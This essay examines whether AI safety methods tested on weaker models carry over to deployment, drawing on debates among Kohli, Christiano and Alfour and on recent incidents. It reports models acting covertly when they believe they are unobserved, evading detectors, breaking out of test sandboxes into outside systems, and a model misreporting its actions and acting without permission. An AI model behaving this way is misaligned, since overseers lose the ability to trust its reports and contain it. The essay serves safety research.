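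Kohli also pointed to Windows, which used to crash all the time until two or three decades of testing and verification made crashes rare. No method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but good tools now settle the question for many programs. Neural networks may be easier to analyse than ordinary software in one respect, because they consist of a few simple operations repeated many times. John Maxwell, who commented on a later discussion of the interview, thought that AI safety might likewise depend more on details than on grand theories. He pointed out that widely used cryptography relies on factoring large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved.

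This view fits iterated amplification fairly well. Each model in the chain is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so developers who make each model reliable before building the next might never face a wholly new problem.

Kohli cautioned that a high score on a data set doesn't mean the problem it represents has been solved. He also said that developers can verify only what they can specify, and that an agent able to take on any task poses a unique challenge because nobody knows what language to specify its behaviour in. Wiblin objected that Windows 98 at least stopped when it failed, whereas a learned system might carry on and do something unintended. Kohli answered that ordinary software can also fail without stopping. That is true, but a program stuck in a loop doesn't try to stop people from fixing it.

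### Where Christiano agreed and disagreed

A few weeks after that interview, Wiblin summarised Kohli's views to Christiano in an exchange that Rob Bensinger (2019) reposted with comments in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano agreed that making AI systems do what people want is tightly linked to making them more capable. He also thought that people would more likely than not find a good solution.

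Christiano's first disagreement was about which kind of progress matters. Some work changes when things become possible, and other work changes the order in which they do. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way to control it is 22 years away. If all research goes 20% faster, the dates become 16.7 and 18.3 years, and dangerous AI still arrives first. He therefore thought that average AI work contributes roughly nothing to alignment, almost by definition. People who want to improve the long-term outcome have to pick problems that the market won't solve in time.

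His second disagreement is more relevant to robustness. Kohli had stressed how hard it is to communicate what people want. Christiano accepted that a system has to understand what people want before it can be useful, so companies will work on that. But he was most worried about systems that understand people's wishes very well and aren't trying to fulfil them, and better communication doesn't help with that problem.

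However, he largely agreed with Kohli about the technical methods. He was enthusiastic about adversarial training, verification and interpretability because he thought present and future systems share the problem of failing catastrophically in new situations. He also thought it useful for researchers to gain experience with the limits of each method. He didn't regard research on present systems as a distraction, but he doubted that what makes a product work well will be enough to make a powerful agent safe.

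Christiano guessed that he was less optimistic than Kohli, but the two published transcripts differ on the chance he gave that people will mess this up and lose most of the value of the future. It is 10% in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) and "tens of percent" in Bensinger's version.

Bensinger wrote that his views were much closer to Christiano's than to Kohli's, but he disagreed with Christiano on two points. He would take it as bad news if AI progress had sped up across the board, which Christiano considered roughly neutral. He also didn't accept that things would have a reasonably good chance of turning out fine without the efforts of people focused on the long term. He didn't argue for either point there. One possible reason for the first is that some safety work takes years of reflection that extra staff and computers can't shorten.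 In the example above, dangerous AI would then arrive after 16.7 years, while finding a way to control it might still take 22.

### Can researchers test the methods before they need them?

Even if advanced systems pose new problems, researchers might be able to study those problems in weaker models. Christiano defended this idea in a December 2022 written debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He was confident that researchers could study *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend, and measure whether their remedies worked. He was less sure about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that, if deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, researchers could study it in advance.

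He also argued that researchers can test what most proposed methods require before models become dangerous. If a method requires people to understand a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand those of a model that isn't yet dangerous. If it requires that a model can't tell an adversary's inputs from real ones, they can check whether current models can. Developers should then choose methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when models become dangerous.

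Alfour expected methods developed in the laboratory to fail in the real world. A deployed system might store information outside its weights, for instance in notes on the internet, where tools that analyze only the weights would miss it. It might also start to represent its knowledge differently, especially if developers had trained it against their interpretability tools.

Christiano asked why either change should happen at about the same time as a catastrophe. If training against a tool makes a model hide things, researchers can see this as soon as they have the tool. Later work supports him, since several teams have trained current models against a detector and found that some became honest and others learned to evade it.

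Alfour then offered a thought experiment. A supervising AI can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning AI learns not to propose bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm appears only much later, and the supervisor approves it. Christiano replied that the story doesn't explain the important step, how the planner improved without the supervisor improving too. In his version, the two are parts of one network and see the same data. One part learns to choose plans that people, helped by the AI, will rate highly, and the other learns to answer questions about those plans accurately. He was working on the danger that the network might use knowledge when it plans that it fails to use when it answers.

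This is a good reply to the claim that laboratory tests must fail, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. Christiano himself listed ways they could mislead. Deceptive alignment might appear without warning. Or, if developers rely on human ratings to prevent a takeover, the method might work up to human level and fail only beyond it.

Christiano also broadly accepted another of Alfour's worries, that a model with tools, even pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that the model can't do alone. Such a combination could disempower everyone even if nothing inside the model represented that aim. Christiano agreed that adversarial training and interpretability wouldn't help much with this. Iterated amplification builds its overseers by combining models, so anyone using it has to address how combinations behave.

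### Small changes and arbitrary inputs

Whether success on present systems would carry over also depends on what counts as success. Most robustness benchmarks for images cover only slight changes to each pixel value. Suppose a network had a perfect certificate for changes of up to 2/255 on small colour photographs. Each of the 3,072 values in a photograph could then take any of five levels out of 256, so the certificate would cover a fraction

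(5/256)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵²⁵¹

of all possible images. Ten thousand certified photographs would bring this to about 10⁻⁵²⁴⁷. The fraction exaggerates the problem, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static. But a second photograph of the same bus, taken from a step to the left, would usually fall outside the certified region too.

A deployed agent may receive any input. Kohli warned that developers can't dismiss a defect by assuming nobody will find it, since either nature or an adversary will. A perfect score on tests that make small changes to inputs would therefore be weak evidence of robustness in an agent that reads incoming email.

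Better evidence would come from kinds of attack that the developers had never seen. They could sort known attacks into kinds, train on half of the kinds, and measure failures on the other half. If the failure rate on unseen kinds fell from 40% after training on ten kinds to 10% after a hundred and 2.5% after a thousand, that would be a reason to expect further progress. If it levelled off at 10%, more training of the same sort probably wouldn't help. KataGo's record against newly trained adversaries looks more like the second pattern.

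Some recent results on language models are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents that do alignment research, in work connected with Anthropic. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and weakness to jailbreaks. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The strongest methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they worked on. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

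This is real evidence of transfer, and the larger models make it particularly relevant because iterated amplification relies on each model to help make a stronger one safe. However, a factor of 4.7 is a modest step. A thousandfold increase in size would take about four and a half such steps, and researchers would have to check that the methods still worked after each one. In addition, public benchmarks already measured all ten failures. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to such well-characterised failures, and even a held-out benchmark for deception tests only the forms of deception that somebody thought to include.

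### When the model knows it is being tested

A benchmark that counts benign failures can reward a malign model, because the model's score will rise as it gets better at recognising tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training models not to act covertly, for example by concealing what they had done. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that the model treats as real.

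Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. It correctly classifies 90% of tests and 90% of real situations. A later model acts covertly at the same two rates but correctly classifies 99% of tests and 99% of real situations.

| | Covert actions in tests | Covert actions in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.59% | 4.51% |
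| Later model | 0.15% | 4.95% |

On the test, the later model looks about four times as safe, but in deployment it is slightly worse. These figures are invented, and the effect would be much smaller if the model's belief about whether it was being tested hardly influenced its behaviour. Developers can measure that influence in current models. If they made a model believe it was being tested, then made it believe it was not, and it behaved the same way both times, they would have more reason to trust the test.

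Developers could also try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, as Christiano suggested to Alfour. To check whether the model can tell the difference, they could reward a copy of it for sorting test inputs from real ones. Asking the model wouldn't be enough, because a deceptive model could lie. But near-chance accuracy on the sorting task could still mislead them. A model that recognises 1% of real inputs with certainty and can only guess about the rest would sort at most 50.5% of an evenly mixed set correctly, yet it could misbehave only on that 1%. Developers would therefore need to look at the inputs on which the copy is most confident.

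According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. They also say not to show a model's written reasoning to the automated graders that score it, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts. These measures are sensible, but developers can only apply a threshold to recognition they can detect.

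### When the judge can't check the answer

When a classifier labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, a person can see the mistake. But for many tasks, an agent trained by iterated amplification is supposed to produce work that no unaided person could check.

Kohli described a related difficulty with much simpler systems. Someone who has heard that cars have four wheels might call a child's four-wheeled scooter a car. The person who described cars can correct the mistake because both people share concepts like size and sitting inside something. Kohli said that researchers still had to find out whether machines share those concepts. An obvious omission from a specification can also go unnoticed. If a programmer asks a computer for a sorting program and specifies only that each item in the result must be smaller than the next, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.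 Anyone can spot that mistake by running the program, but an equivalent gap in the specification of a national budget would be much harder to spot.

Researchers can study this with present models if they know the answer and hide it from the judge. They could give a weak judge several model copies to help it assess a stronger model, measure how many planted faults it misses, and repeat the experiment with increasingly large gaps in ability. Alfour's thought experiment suggests another version, in which researchers train a supervisor on simulated plans that last a day, then ask it to judge plans that last a month, whose outcomes they can check by running the simulation. If its accuracy held up on the longer plans, that would give some support to Christiano's claim that the supervisor improves along with the planner. If its accuracy collapsed while the planner kept improving, Alfour would have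 the mechanism that Christiano asked him for.

Such experiments would still cover only problems whose answers people can find by some other means. For other problems, developers would have to extrapolate, and Christiano feared that methods tuned to human judgement might fail there.

Another response is to limit how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, which could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The evaluations used to set common benchmarks would include *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts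 the next piece of text.

That fits Christiano's hope that the overseer will stay ahead of the model, but it explicitly requires training to stop if monitoring falls behind. In iterated amplification, earlier models form part of the monitor, so developers would have to decide whether "human understanding" includes what people understand only because an AI system explained it to them.

### When there may be only one attempt

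Software became reliable because programs failed, people noticed, and engineers fixed them. Benchmarks work the same way, since developers can retrain a model that fails one and test it again. But after a catastrophe, there might be nobody able to retrain the model.

Testing a model before deployment is safe only if the test environment contains it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. In September, another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. These incidents were recoverable, but they show that a model can do harm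 during a test, so developers can't assume that repeated trials are safe.

Between the two incidents, OpenAI did roughly what Christiano recommends. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This method works if problems in a large run also appear in a small one, perhaps more weakly. Alfour worried about abrupt changes that a small run wouldn't reveal.

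Good conduct doesn't automatically pass from one version of a model to the next. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release. Testing was useful here, because it found a problem and the company acted on it. But the result is also evidence against assuming that a developer who has verified one model can trust its successor, and iterated amplification has to justify that step in every round.

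No one has reported that OpenAI trained any of these agents with the full amplification scheme, or that the models in the Apollo and automated-researcher studies were trained that way. The evidence therefore concerns the general problem of moving from tests to deployment. An amplified overseer might have caught some of these failures during training, or it might have failed in the same ways.

OpenAI now wants developers to make the argument for safety before training goes ahead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, so developers would have to explain why a system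 was safe enough to build as well as to release.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines included tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live monitor that can pause a run before it causes harm. The Indian Express noted that they covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

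By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, it therefore relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, keeps models off the live internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access in deployment.

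It is reasonable for a laboratory to remove a model's sandbox after testing, but developers then rely more on alignment just as the conditions under which they tested it change. A model that behaves well in a sandbox may be aligned, or it may have few opportunities to misbehave there. Developers need a safety case that distinguishes these explanations before they remove the sandbox.

One useful test would be to make developers predict, before each release, how often deception, unauthorised actions and other failures short of catastrophe will occur in deployment, using only results from tests and smaller runs. Independent reviewers could then compare the forecasts with what happened. Accurate forecasts over several generations would show that evidence from tests carries over to deployment, at least for failures common enough to count.

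The record alone would never be long enough. Suppose developers have predicted correctly at five successive steps up in capability, and treat the steps as independent trials with the same chance of an unpleasant surprise. At 95% confidence, that chance could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

After 20 successes, the risk of failure could still be 14%. To claim a much smaller risk, developers would need to explain why the mechanism that kept earlier models safe should also work in the next one, and test that explanation where it is most likely to fail.
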